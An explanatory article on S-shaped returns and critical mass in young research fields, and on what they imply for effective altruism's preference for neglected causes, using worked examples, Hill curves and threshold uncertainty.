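# S-shaped returns, critical mass and increasing returns in young research fields

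## Returns, margins and the case for neglected problems

A returns curve relates the total results of an activity to the total effort or money put into it. Returns are S-shaped when the curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Some writers on science and philanthropy expect this shape in young research fields, where early work may yield little until the field reaches a critical mass (loosely, the size at which it becomes productive or can sustain itself). The shape matters when deciding where the next researcher or grant should go. A common rule is to give the money, other things equal, to the problem that has received the least so far. This rule is popular in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or labour. The rule depends on the belief that returns are highest at the very start.

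### Total, average and marginal returns

The vocabulary comes from economics, and a clothes shop is enough to explain it. In Saylor Academy's *Chapter 8 Production and Cost*, part of an introductory textbook, a shop has a fixed amount of space and equipment and takes on tailors one at a time. The first five change its daily output like this:

| Tailors | Total jackets | Average per tailor | Added by the newest tailor (marginal) |
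|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.00 | 1 |

The average return is the total divided by the number of tailors. The marginal return is what one more tailor adds, which is the slope of the curve on a graph of the total. The third tailor adds 4 jackets, more than the 1.5 that the first two averaged, so the average rises to 2.33. The fourth adds 2, which is less than 2.33, so the average falls.

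An owner deciding whether to hire should look at the last column. An owner with four tailors who relied on the average would expect a fifth to add more than two jackets a day, but the fifth would add only one. Donors can make the same mistake if they rely on a field's record of results per dollar, which is an average over all its past work, because a new donation funds only future work.

Over the first three hires the marginal return rises, because the tailors can specialise: one cuts the cloth, another sews the seams, another does the buttonholes. Economists call this increasing returns, and the matching stretch of the curve, which gets steeper as it goes, is convex. From the fourth tailor on, the shop has diminishing returns and the curve is concave. Diminishing is not the same as negative. The fourth and fifth tailors still add jackets, just fewer than the third did. (In the textbook example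 output does eventually fall, after the seventh tailor, when the shop is too crowded to work in.)

Diminishing returns must eventually set in wherever some input stays fixed. The textbook's argument is that otherwise a vegetable plot ten feet square could feed the whole world, given enough gardeners. This is a good argument, but it shows only that returns diminish eventually. Marginal returns can still rise at first, as they do in the clothes shop.

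### The three-factor framework

In research and charity, good opportunities are in fixed supply. In his talk *Prospecting for Gold*, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) compared them to gold in a place where nobody has dug. The first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, later ones need shovels, and eventually it takes large teams and heavy machinery to get a little more. His example was mass vaccination in poor countries, which he thought was probably the best buy in global health until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it. The opportunities left for other donors were still good, but not as good as before.

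If opportunities run out in this order, it helps to know how many people have already worked on a problem. This is why effective altruists consider neglectedness, along with importance and tractability, when they compare problems. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes how this grantmaker, formerly Open Philanthropy, uses these criteria to choose which areas to fund. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Tractability is whether more money can bring significant progress. Neglectedness is how little attention and money the problem already gets. *Strategic Cause Selection* gives the example of cancer, which kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts roughly a hundred times as much research money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), or about twelve times as much per death.

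Stated like this, the three parts are a checklist, and a checklist can't tell a donor how much neglectedness should count against, say, a poor score on tractability. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, turned the list into arithmetic. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, importance goes by the name of scale and tractability by the name of solvability, and each of the three is a ratio:

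- scale: good done, per percentage point of the problem solved
- solvability: percentage points of the problem solved, per percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources, per extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which is the marginal return a donor wants to know.

In an invented example, fully solving a problem would be worth a million years of healthy life, so each percentage point solved is worth 10,000 years. People spend $10 million a year on the problem, and each 1% increase in spending solves another 0.1% of it. A donor who gives $100,000 raises spending by 1% and buys 1,000 years of healthy life for $100 each. If annual spending were only $1 million and everything else were the same, a 1% increase would cost $10,000, and a year of healthy life would cost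 $10.

Differences in neglectedness between real problems are often far larger than that. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, a gap of at least three thousand to one. Because such ratios are unwieldy, it converts each factor to points, with two points for every tenfold difference, and adds them up. The spending gap comes to about seven points. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their combined scores differ by four points, so neglectedness alone can decide a comparison if the other two factors are roughly equal.

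80,000 Hours doesn't believe that the real differences between problems are as large as the scores suggest. It also assumes that any given problem already receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. It warns that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for staying away, and sometimes they stay away because the problem is too hard.

### Why a tenth of the money should mean ten times the effect

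The invented example depended on an unstated assumption that solvability would stay the same when spending fell from $10 million to $1 million. Simple algebra shows how much this assumption affects the result.

Write *x* for the resources already in a problem, *F*(*x*) for the share of the problem that those resources solve, and *S* for the value of solving all of it. An extra dollar is worth *S* × *F*′(*x*), where *F*′(*x*) is the slope of the returns curve at *x*. Multiply and divide by *x*, and the same quantity becomes

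*S* × [*x* · *F*′(*x*)] × (1/*x*)

The three factors are again scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. Cotton-Barratt presented this factorisation in his talk and rightly remarked that it is mathematically trivial, so it holds for every possible curve, including S-shaped ones. But on most curves the term in square brackets changes with *x*. A neglected problem has a large 1/*x*, but if its bracketed term is small enough, the advantage disappears.

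For neglectedness to work as a multiplier in its own right, the bracket has to stay constant. Call the constant *k*. Then *x* · *F*′(*x*) = *k*, so *F*′(*x*) = *k*/*x*, and the only curves with that slope are logarithms:

*F*(*x*) = *k* ln *x* + a constant

On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem, about 0.69*k*, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. The marginal value of a dollar is *Sk*/*x*, so if two problems have the same *S* and *k*, an extra dollar has ten times the value on the one with a tenth of the resources.

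In practice, *x* can be measured in more than one way. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by current annual spending, but progress presumably depends on everything people have put in so far. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, showed that the two measures are proportional if funding has grown at a constant rate, but the ratio depends on that rate. By his formula, a field whose budget has always grown by 3% a year has accumulated about 34 times its current annual spending, while one that has grown by 50% a year has accumulated three times. Two fields with identical budgets can therefore differ more than tenfold in accumulated effort, and a young, fast-growing field is much nearer the start of its curve than one would guess from its budget.

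### How good is the logarithm?

Logarithmic returns are an assumption, though 80,000 Hours thinks they are the most likely shape. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, called the pattern a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation. He assumes that the problems in a field range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about the same number at each order, and that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. If researchers start with the easy ones, each further order of magnitude takes about ten times as many resources as the last and yields about the same benefit, so every doubling of resources produces roughly the same gain.

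If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, results should arrive at a steady pace, and some evidence fits this. Cotton-Barratt pointed to new drug approvals in the United States, whose annual number has stayed roughly level while research spending grew exponentially. He granted that there may be other reasons for this in the drug industry. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had argued in 1978 from a similar pattern in science at large, where first-rate discoveries continued at a constant pace as resources multiplied. Both cases concern big, established enterprises, so they are weak evidence about a field with a dozen people in it.

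Neglectedness counts for less under some other concave curves. According to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a flatter curve. On that curve, the marginal return is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power 0.375, rather than to spending itself. An option with a tenth of the funding then does about 2.4 times as much good per extra dollar. This still favours the neglected option, but a modest disadvantage in scale or tractability would cancel the benefit.

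The logarithm is least believable at the beginning. As *x* approaches zero, *k*/*x* grows without limit, so the first dollar into an untouched problem would be infinitely valuable. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the approximation can fail near the start and end of a field, and guessed that early returns might be higher than the logarithm implies. He also cited work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. A square root is also concave, but less sharply, so a tenth of the effort would mean about three times the marginal return. Cotton-Barratt noted that it isn't clear whether a count of eminent people is a good measure of progress.

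### The first stretch of the curve

The logarithmic, square-root and GiveWell curves are all steepest at the left-hand edge. They describe a field where the easiest gains are available to the first person who arrives.

A new research field may not be such a place. Imagine five people who want to study something nobody has studied before. They have no agreed vocabulary, so they spend two years discovering that they have been using the same term for three different things. They have no way to detect what they want to study, so they spend another three years building an instrument. After five years they have answered none of their original questions. A sixth researcher then learns the vocabulary from a review article, borrows the instrument and answers one of those questions within months. Measured by questions answered, the first five had a marginal return of zero and the sixth had a positive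 one, but the sixth could not have answered anything without their work.

Advocates of the neglectedness rule acknowledge possible exceptions. 80,000 Hours says returns might increase at very small scales within a problem area, but it is unsure even of that, because exploring a new problem also yields information about whether it is worth more work. Cotton-Barratt's list of cases where his model might fail includes tasks that require a large, predictable amount of work before success is possible.

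Suppose one shop has three tailors, another has four, and a new tailor is looking for a job. The smaller shop would gain two jackets a day from the hire and the larger one only one, so the rule of going where the fewest people have gone gives the right answer. Now suppose the shops have one tailor and two. The smaller shop would gain two jackets a day and the larger one four, so the same rule picks the wrong shop. Whether the rule works for choosing between young research fields depends on whether they resemble the second pair of shops, with each of the first few researchers adding more than the one before.

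## Threshold, fixed-cost and S-shaped models of returns

The clothes shop gets increasing returns because its tailors can specialise. A research field may start slowly for other reasons, and these produce different curves. Four common models are a step, a fixed cost followed by constant returns, the logistic curve and the Hill curve. In each, *x* is the effort spent so far and *f*(*x*) is the total result.

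### Four models of a slow start

With a step function, a project yields nothing until effort reaches a threshold *T*, and then its whole value *V* arrives at once:

*f*(*x*) = 0 if *x* < *T*; *V* if *x* ≥ *T*

Behavioral Scientist's *What Shape Does Progress Take?* illustrates threshold returns with a bridge of ten segments. Nobody can cross on the first nine, the tenth completes the bridge, and an eleventh is useless. Research returns follow the same pattern when an apparatus works only with every part in place. The marginal return is zero for every part except the last, although the last part would be worthless without the others.

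A fixed cost is more forgiving. A field has to spend *F* before it gets any results, but afterwards every unit of effort yields the same amount, *c*:

*f*(*x*) = 0 if *x* ≤ *F*; *c*(*x* − *F*) if *x* > *F*

The five years that the five researchers spent on a vocabulary and an instrument were a cost of this kind. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) described similar costs in animal welfare for problems that almost nobody works on, such as the treatment of fish used as bait. There is no existing knowledge to build on, everyone in a new organisation is a beginner without a mentor, and potential supporters have never heard of the problem. A comment under the post quotes Oesterheld (2017), who guessed in the blog post *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that the first $10,000 in most causes probably goes on setting priorities, organising, and projects that turn out to be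 poor choices.

The logistic curve rises smoothly:

*f*(*x*) = *V* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*x* − *m*)))

Half the value has been reached at the midpoint *m*, and *r* sets how steep the curve is. The marginal return is proportional to the results already found multiplied by the results still to be found. This would suit a field where each finding suggests others, until few remain. The curve is symmetrical, so marginal returns peak at the midpoint. Because *f*(0) is slightly above zero, the field has some results before anyone has worked on it. Subtracting *f*(0) from the whole curve solves this.

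The Hill curve, which comes from biochemistry, starts at exactly zero. With the total value set to 1, it is

*f*(*x*) = *xⁿ* / (*Kⁿ* + *xⁿ*)

Value reaches half its maximum when *x* = *K*. The exponent *n* controls how slow the start is, and the curve is S-shaped only if *n* is greater than 1. Far below *K*, value grows roughly as *xⁿ*, so with *n* = 3, doubling effort multiplies it by about eight. A field might behave like this if every result needs a concept, an instrument and a set of measurements. If the chance of having each grows in proportion to effort, independently of the others, the chance of having all three grows as the cube of effort.

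Fixed costs can also produce an S-shaped curve when combined with complementarity, where one person's work raises the productivity of another's. Alvarez, Buera and Trachter (2026) modelled firms that each pay a fixed cost to adopt new technology. In one version of the model, the economy's production function (its returns curve) is S-shaped whenever complementarities are strong.

In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, a study of how groups act together, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) wrote that economists usually assume returns follow some kind of S-curve, but warned that so general a shape hides how long each part of the curve lasts. In one of their examples, residents phone city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, and by the sixth it is 90%. In a poor area with little political clout, 20 calls give a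 1% chance, 40 give 10% and 60 give 90%. Both sets of numbers can be parts of an S-curve, but the middle-class area has no slow start.

### A worked curve

The example below uses a Hill curve with *n* = 3, *K* = 100 and effort measured in researcher-years. Average and marginal returns are in percentage points of the field's total value per researcher-year.

| Researcher-years | Share of total value | Average return | Marginal return |
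|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 11% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 79 | 33% | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 126 | 67% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 89% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 96% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Marginal returns rise until the inflection point at about 79 researcher-years. Between 79 and 126 they fall, but an extra researcher-year still adds more than the average of the earlier ones, so the average keeps rising. Beyond 126, an extra researcher-year adds less than the average and pulls it down.

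Between 79 and 126, marginal returns are falling even though the field's results per researcher-year are still improving. A funder who sees that improvement might wrongly conclude that returns are still increasing.

The peak of the average return can be found with a ruler laid from the origin of the graph to a point on the curve. The ruler's slope is the point's height divided by its horizontal distance, *f*(*x*)/*x*, which is the average return. As the point moves right, the ruler gets steeper until it just touches the curve at 126, then gets flatter. At 126 the ruler and the curve have the same slope, so the average and marginal returns are equal.

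Algebra gives the same answer. The marginal return on a Hill curve is *n* · *f*(*x*) · (1 − *f*(*x*)) / *x*. Setting this equal to the average return, *f*(*x*)/*x*, gives 1 − *f*(*x*) = 1/*n*, so the average peaks when the field has produced 1 − 1/*n* of its value. With *n* = 3, that fraction is two thirds, and the field reaches it at *K* · (*n* − 1)^(1/*n*), or 100 times the cube root of 2. The inflection point is at *K* · ((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))^(1/*n*), or 100 times the cube root of a half.

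With a step function, the average return is highest at the threshold. With a fixed cost followed by constant returns, the average keeps rising towards the marginal return *c* without reaching it. Real fields eventually run out of good opportunities, so a fixed cost followed by diminishing returns is more realistic, and in that model the average does peak.

All of this depends on knowing *K*. A field that has used 50 researcher-years has produced 11% of its value if *K* is 100, but 99% if *K* is 10. Oesterheld pointed out that returns curves generally differ in scale as well as shape, so it is hard to infer the value of the next dollar from the resources already invested.

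The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) distinguishes an organisation's true returns, which a donor can't observe, from the returns a donor should expect given what the donor knows. In a note, the author accepts that true returns often increase over some intervals, but thinks that expected returns generally diminish. Both can be true because a donor who doesn't know where a threshold lies has to average over the places it might be.

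### Effort, time and the horizontal axis

The Hill curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *x*, so it looks like an S on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples of effort. This is true for any value of *n*, even *n* = 1, when the first unit of effort yields the most.

Returns have been measured closely in some AI training, where the effort is computing time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fits a Hill curve to the scores of language models during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. In the larger runs, the exponent ranged from 1.09 to 2.44. The lowest value was for coding problems, where the formula for the inflection point puts the peak of marginal returns at about 94 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). But the fits generally left out about the first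 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rose almost in a straight line, so the S in the coding plot is not evidence of increasing returns. A run with larger batches of training problems had an exponent of 1.70, and its peak would be at about 4,900 GPU-hours. This is inside the fitted range, so the increasing returns there may be real.

Data from the middle of a curve may not be enough to identify its shape. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-curve and a straight line, both on a logarithmic axis, as descriptions of a language model's scores during similar training. The straight line amounts to logarithmic returns, and both fitted the observed range well. Beyond that range, the wrong choice can give very inaccurate predictions. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, which is concave, to the first half of their longest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every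 problem. The scores instead levelled off at around 65%, almost exactly the ceiling that the Hill form had predicted.

Few research fields have records this good, and the data they do have are usually plotted against calendar time. The number of papers in a field often follows a logistic curve, but this mostly measures the field's size, which is closer to effort than to results. A technology's performance, such as the range of electric cars, may also follow an S-curve, but that curve combines the effects of changing budgets, ideas borrowed from other fields and physical limits. Neither curve shows how much an extra researcher would add.

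Results can follow an S over time even if returns diminish from the first day. In this invented field, total results are the square root of total effort:

| Year | Total researcher-years | Total results | Results added since the previous row | Results per added researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 25 | 5 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.07 |
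| 20 | 144 | 12 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 169 | 13 | 1 | 0.04 |

Results arrive slowly, then quickly, then slowly again because the field's hiring followed the same pattern. No extra researcher-year added more than the one before.

A straight line over time can also mislead. The drug approvals that Cotton-Barratt discussed look like constant returns when plotted against time, but like steeply diminishing returns when plotted against research spending.

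Delayed effects can also be mistaken for increasing returns. Behavioral Scientist cites the Moving to Opportunity experiment, which in the 1990s gave some American families in public housing vouchers for moving to low-poverty neighbourhoods. The hoped-for gains in earnings and employment didn't seem to appear. In 2016 Raj Chetty and his coauthors reported that children whose families received the vouchers before they turned 13 were earning more as adults than similar children without them. This is a good reason not to judge a programme too early, but it isn't evidence of increasing returns to effort, because the later result required time for the children to grow up and no additional vouchers.

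### Knowledge and its value

Even when the horizontal axis shows effort, "results" can mean either knowledge or the good that the knowledge does, and either curve can be S-shaped. Knowledge can grow slowly at first because researchers lack an instrument. In other cases, researchers may learn at a steady or even diminishing rate, but nobody benefits until the last piece of knowledge is in place. For example, if knowledge grows as the square root of effort and its value grows as the fourth power of knowledge, doubling the effort yields only 41% more knowledge but four times the value.

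Some effective altruists use the term "clustered-value problems" for problems that produce benefits only once they are completely solved. These problems fit badly into the three-factor framework because nearly all the good comes from solving the last percentage point.

If a breakthrough takes 10,000 hours of work, the value of an extra hour now depends on how much work other people will do. The extra hour brings the breakthrough only slightly closer if they are going to finish anyway, and achieves nothing if they are going to give up after 6,000 hours. Giving every hour the same credit afterwards is reasonable, because all of them were needed, easy and hard. But that doesn't tell a donor what an extra hour is worth now, so it doesn't show that diminishing returns are irrelevant to such problems.

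A funder can notice when a field is slow to produce knowledge, because there are few findings to read. A delay in value is harder to spot, because the field may publish steadily and look healthy by every academic measure but still run out of money before it has helped anyone.

### A vaccine, a proof and a dataset

An unfinished vaccine protects nobody, so the value of research on a single vaccine is close to a step function. Knowledge accumulates more evenly, and a team whose vaccine fails in trials may still have learned which part of the virus to target. The shape of returns also depends on what counts as effort. If effort includes manufacturing and delivery, the research becomes a fixed cost, followed by roughly constant returns as each dose protects another person. Returns to further doses diminish if health services vaccinate the people at greatest risk first.

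The returns to work on a single theorem also follow a step function, because a proof with a gap isn't a proof, although other mathematicians may find uses for the lemmas. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), an AI system attempts a large set of target theorems, and the share it has proved follows a Hill-type curve as the number of attempts grows. The total rises smoothly because the system proves different theorems at different times.

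The logarithm that Cotton-Barratt derived is also a sum over many problems, but the problems vary widely in difficulty and researchers start with the easy ones. If researchers instead work on all the problems at once, and most are about equally hard, the total will look more like a step, with hardly any results for a long time and then a great many.

A dataset usually begins with a fixed cost, because someone has to design the study, get permission and write the software. After that, every record is useful, but returns diminish. The margin of error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many. The dataset's value can still have a threshold. If doctors need it to decide whether to prescribe a drug that helps one patient in fifty, the first twenty records are almost worthless, however carefully researchers collected them.

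## What happens when nobody knows where the threshold is

A donor who knew that a project would succeed after exactly 100 researcher-years could pay for all of them or stay out. Usually nobody knows the threshold. A donor who thinks the project might need only ten researcher-years, or as many as ten thousand, has to average over every threshold that seems possible. The returns curve for any single threshold is a step, but the average is smooth and may show diminishing returns from the start.

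### Averaging over steps

Take a project whose returns follow a step function, worth *V* at a threshold *T* that nobody knows. Before work begins, the expected result of spending *x* is *V* times the probability that *T* is no greater than *x*. One more unit of effort makes a difference only if it is the unit that reaches the threshold, so its expected value is

*V* × *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the threshold at *x* (roughly, the chance that the threshold lies within the next unit). Expected returns increase where this density rises and diminish where it falls. The examples below set *V* to 1.

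Cotton-Barratt applied this model to problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where people can't guess the difficulty even to within an order of magnitude. His simplest version treats every order of magnitude within some range as equally likely. If the range runs from 1 to 10,000 units of effort, there is a 25% chance that the threshold lies between 1 and 10, a 25% chance that it lies between 10 and 100, and so on. The density is then 1/(9.21*x*), where 9.21 is the natural logarithm of 10,000. After 10 units, the next one has about a 1% chance of success, after 100 about 0.1%, and after 1,000 about 0.01%. Expected returns are logarithmic, as the neglectedness rule requires, although the project will either succeed suddenly or not at all.

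A donor with a better idea of the difficulty might use a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic axis. In the table, the median threshold is always 100, and only the donor's uncertainty changes.

| Standard deviation (natural log scale) | Two-thirds chance that the threshold is between | Expected marginal value rises until | Chance that the threshold is below that point |
|---|---|---|---|
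| 0.5 | 61 and 165 | 78 | 31% |
| 1 | 37 and 272 | 37 | 16% |
| 2 | 14 and 739 | 2 | 2% |

Wide uncertainty about the threshold almost eliminates the region of increasing returns. With a standard deviation of 2, the second unit of effort has about a 1.5% chance of being the one that reaches the threshold, compared with about 0.2% for the 101st. A very low threshold is unlikely, but that small probability is divided among only a few units, so each has a relatively high chance.

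The same thing happens to smooth S-curves. The Hill curve with *n* = 3 and *K* = 100 has its inflection point at 79 researcher-years. If the donor's beliefs about *K* are lognormal, with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, expected marginal returns peak at about 26 researcher-years. With a standard deviation of 2, they peak just above 1.

### After some failures

A donor who arrives after 1,000 units have been spent without success knows that the threshold can't be below 1,000, which someone planning the project at the outset didn't know. If every order of magnitude up to 10,000 was equally likely beforehand, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives the chance of success with the next unit as 1/(*x*(ln 10,000 − ln *x*)), where *x* is the number of units already spent.

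| Units already spent | Chance for the next unit, judged at the outset | Chance for the next unit, given failure so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 3,680 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 9,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 950 |

The chance in the last column falls until about 3,680 units (10,000 divided by *e*). It then rises because the donor is certain that the threshold is no higher than 10,000, and few possible values remain.

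Certainty of this kind is rare. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search without it, for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. At first, each drawer has a 10% chance of holding the letter. After four empty drawers, the chance for the next one has risen to 17%, but the chance that the letter is in the desk at all has fallen to 67%. After seven, both chances are 33%. The searcher is right to become more hopeful about the next drawer while becoming less hopeful about the desk.

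In the desk example, the chance of success in the next drawer rises despite the 20% doubt because every drawer takes the same effort to search. But in the log-even case, each order of magnitude takes ten times as many units to search as the last, and the late rise disappears if the donor thinks there is even a 10% chance that the project can't succeed within 10,000 units.

Someone with no idea of the scale of a problem might not want to assume an upper limit on the effort it needs. Cotton-Barratt showed that the chance of success from the next unit of effort is then *α*/*x*, where *α* is a constant and *x* is the effort spent so far, so the chance keeps falling as the effort grows. With *α* = 1, a project that has failed for 50 researcher-years has an even chance of succeeding within the next 50, and one that has failed for 100 has an even chance within the next 100. These formulas take account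 only of the lack of success so far. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that people often know more, for example that another $100 spent on fusion today will almost certainly not produce a reactor today.

It also matters whether the failures were attempts at the same thing. In what economists call a bandit model, a researcher keeps trying one project of unknown quality, loses hope with each failure and eventually stops. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, modelled a researcher with many projects, of which at most one can succeed. Their example is the search for whether malaria spreads through soil, water or a living host. A failed soil test may mean that the method can't detect the parasite, but if the method works, water and a living host become more likely. Even though projects in the model get more expensive without limit, a researcher who was right to start should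 never give up, but should search less and less intensively. The result assumes that each failure rules out a project for good and that untried ones always remain.

### When increasing returns survive

Carl Shulman, a researcher involved in effective altruism, used the averaging argument in an online discussion of increasing returns. Another writer had suggested that a donor with increasing returns might do well to bet all the money at roulette, because twice the money could do far more than twice the good. Shulman doubted that effective altruist spending as a whole has increasing returns, partly because uncertainty about what such projects cost makes their expected returns diminish.

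Expected returns diminish if the uncertainty about the threshold is wide and a low threshold is a real possibility, but they can increase if there is good evidence that the threshold is only a little above present effort. Suppose a field has used 70 units and its threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120. Ten more units achieve nothing, thirty more give a 50% chance of success, and fifty more make success certain. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 70 to 700,000, with every order of magnitude equally likely, expected returns diminish from the next unit on. If it lies between 8,000 and 12,000, returns increase, but a donor who can pay for only fifty units gets nothing.

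Good evidence about a threshold often comes from the routine part of a project. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but a second million dollars was obviously not going to get one to billions of people, while a second hundred billion might have. Attempts to measure the critical size of research groups would provide similar evidence about science if they succeeded.

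Shulman himself gave an exception. Finding a good charity takes about as much research for a gift of $1,000 as for one of $100,000, so small donors can roughly predict how much work they face. This is one reason for donor lotteries, in which, say, a hundred people put in $1,000 each and a random winner decides where the whole sum goes. The winner can justify spending a few weeks on research that would have been a waste for any of them alone.

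Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, doubt that donors can do these calculations when benefits come in lumps. They discuss social customs that persist because everyone expects everyone else to follow them. Footbinding in China, for example, lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. A charity fighting such a custom may have achieved nothing visible just before it succeeds, so past returns are a poor guide to the next dollar. They add that often all anyone knows is that the tipping point lies somewhere between one person and everyone.

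One can still calculate an expected value from so little, but the result depends heavily on how one expresses ignorance. In a population of 10,000, treating every number as equally likely to be the threshold gives each person won over the same 1-in-10,000 chance of being decisive, so expected returns are constant. Treating every order of magnitude as equally likely gives the person after the tenth about a hundred times that chance, and the chance falls with each further person, so expected returns diminish. The evidence doesn't favour either assumption, so Côté and Steuwer have a point: diminishing returns that come only from a choice of prior shouldn't count as a finding about the project. They accept that donors can handle cases like a water treatment plant, where engineers can estimate the fixed cost.

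### How groups respond

Uncertainty about a threshold also affects whether people contribute. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) models a group whose members each decide whether to contribute at a fixed cost, and everyone benefits if enough of them do. A self-interested member contributes only if the chance that their contribution is decisive is at least the cost divided by the benefit.

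McBride proved that more uncertainty about the threshold raises contributions when the benefit is large enough compared with the cost, and can lower them when the benefit is small. For example, suppose each contribution costs $10 and success is worth $100 to each member, so people contribute if they have at least a 10% chance of being decisive. If the threshold is four, five or six contributors, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, up to six people contribute. If it ranges from two to eight, with probabilities of 4%, 12%, 20%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%, a seventh person also contributes, because they have a 12% chance of being decisive. But if success is worth only $33 to each member, everyone needs about a 30% chance, and the wider range reduces the number of contributors from five to none because nobody's chance exceeds 28%.

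In McBride's laboratory experiment, people followed these predictions only moderately well. They contributed more when they thought their contribution was more likely to be decisive, but they didn't maximise their expected payoffs. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse under uncertainty, especially when players didn't know the probabilities. These were small games with artificial stakes, but founders of a new field rarely know the probabilities either.

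### Many thresholds at once

Uncertainty about the threshold makes the expected returns curve smooth, but the actual curve may still have a sharp jump. In a field with many separate problems, the actual curve can also be fairly smooth, as it was for the AI system's large set of theorems.

Cotton-Barratt tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort, and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before it, so the hardest takes 125. The table compares how many problems are solved if researchers start with the easiest or divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones.

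| Total effort | Solved, easiest first | Solved, all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

Starting with the easiest problems gives diminishing returns almost immediately. Working on every problem at once gives a slow start, with one solved in the first 100 units and fifteen in the second. After that, returns diminish, though less steeply than a logarithm. Researchers in a new field may not know which problems are easy, so their early results could be closer to those in the right-hand column.

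The spreadsheet also assumes that the problems are independent. If all 100 need the same instrument, and it takes 500 units to build, every result in the table comes 500 units later. Even researchers who start with the easiest problem have solved none at 500 units, then 36 at 600. Adding more problems that need the instrument doesn't smooth out the wait. Adding problems also helps little if one discovery is worth more than all the others together, a case that Cotton-Barratt excluded.

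### What the first effort teaches

The first work in an unexplored field may also show whether further work is worth doing, which is why 80,000 Hours doubts that returns increase at small scales.

Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of producing benefits worth $1 billion. Otherwise it produces nothing. Paying for it without knowing whether it will succeed breaks even on average. Now suppose a $5 million pilot study would reveal whether it will succeed. The donor can run the pilot and fund the full programme only if the result is positive, for an expected gain of $85 million (10% of $900 million, minus the $5 million). Each dollar spent on the pilot adds $18 of expected value, although the pilot benefits nobody directly, while each dollar spent on the full programme returns $10 even after a positive result.

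The pilot is worth funding only if some donor is ready to put up the $100 million when the results are good. The early work also has to look different in a promising field than in a hopeless one, and sometimes it doesn't. If the pilot first has to build a $50 million instrument, the information has its own threshold, and the first $5 million buys none of it. The five researchers who began without a vocabulary or an instrument were in this position. A donor who visited them in the second year would have found five people arguing about words, just as in a field with no future.

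## Does an S-curve reverse the preference for neglected causes?

Averaging over possible thresholds smooths out many S-curves, but donors sometimes know roughly how much work a cause needs. Several effective altruists have argued that in such cases the preference for neglected causes can be backwards. The argument has four premises:

1. Two causes, equally valuable if solved, both have S-shaped returns.
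2. The neglected cause is well below its inflection point.
3. The busier cause is on the steep part of its curve.
4. The donor can add only a little to either.

If all four are true, an extra dollar does more good in the busier cause.

The word "well" in the second premise matters because the argument works only if the neglected cause is near the flat beginning of its curve. On the Hill curve with *n* = 3 and *K* = 100, a cause with 70 researcher-years is still below its inflection point at 79. But an extra researcher-year there adds 0.82 percentage points of the cause's total value, compared with 0.53 for a cause at 126.

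### Who has made the argument

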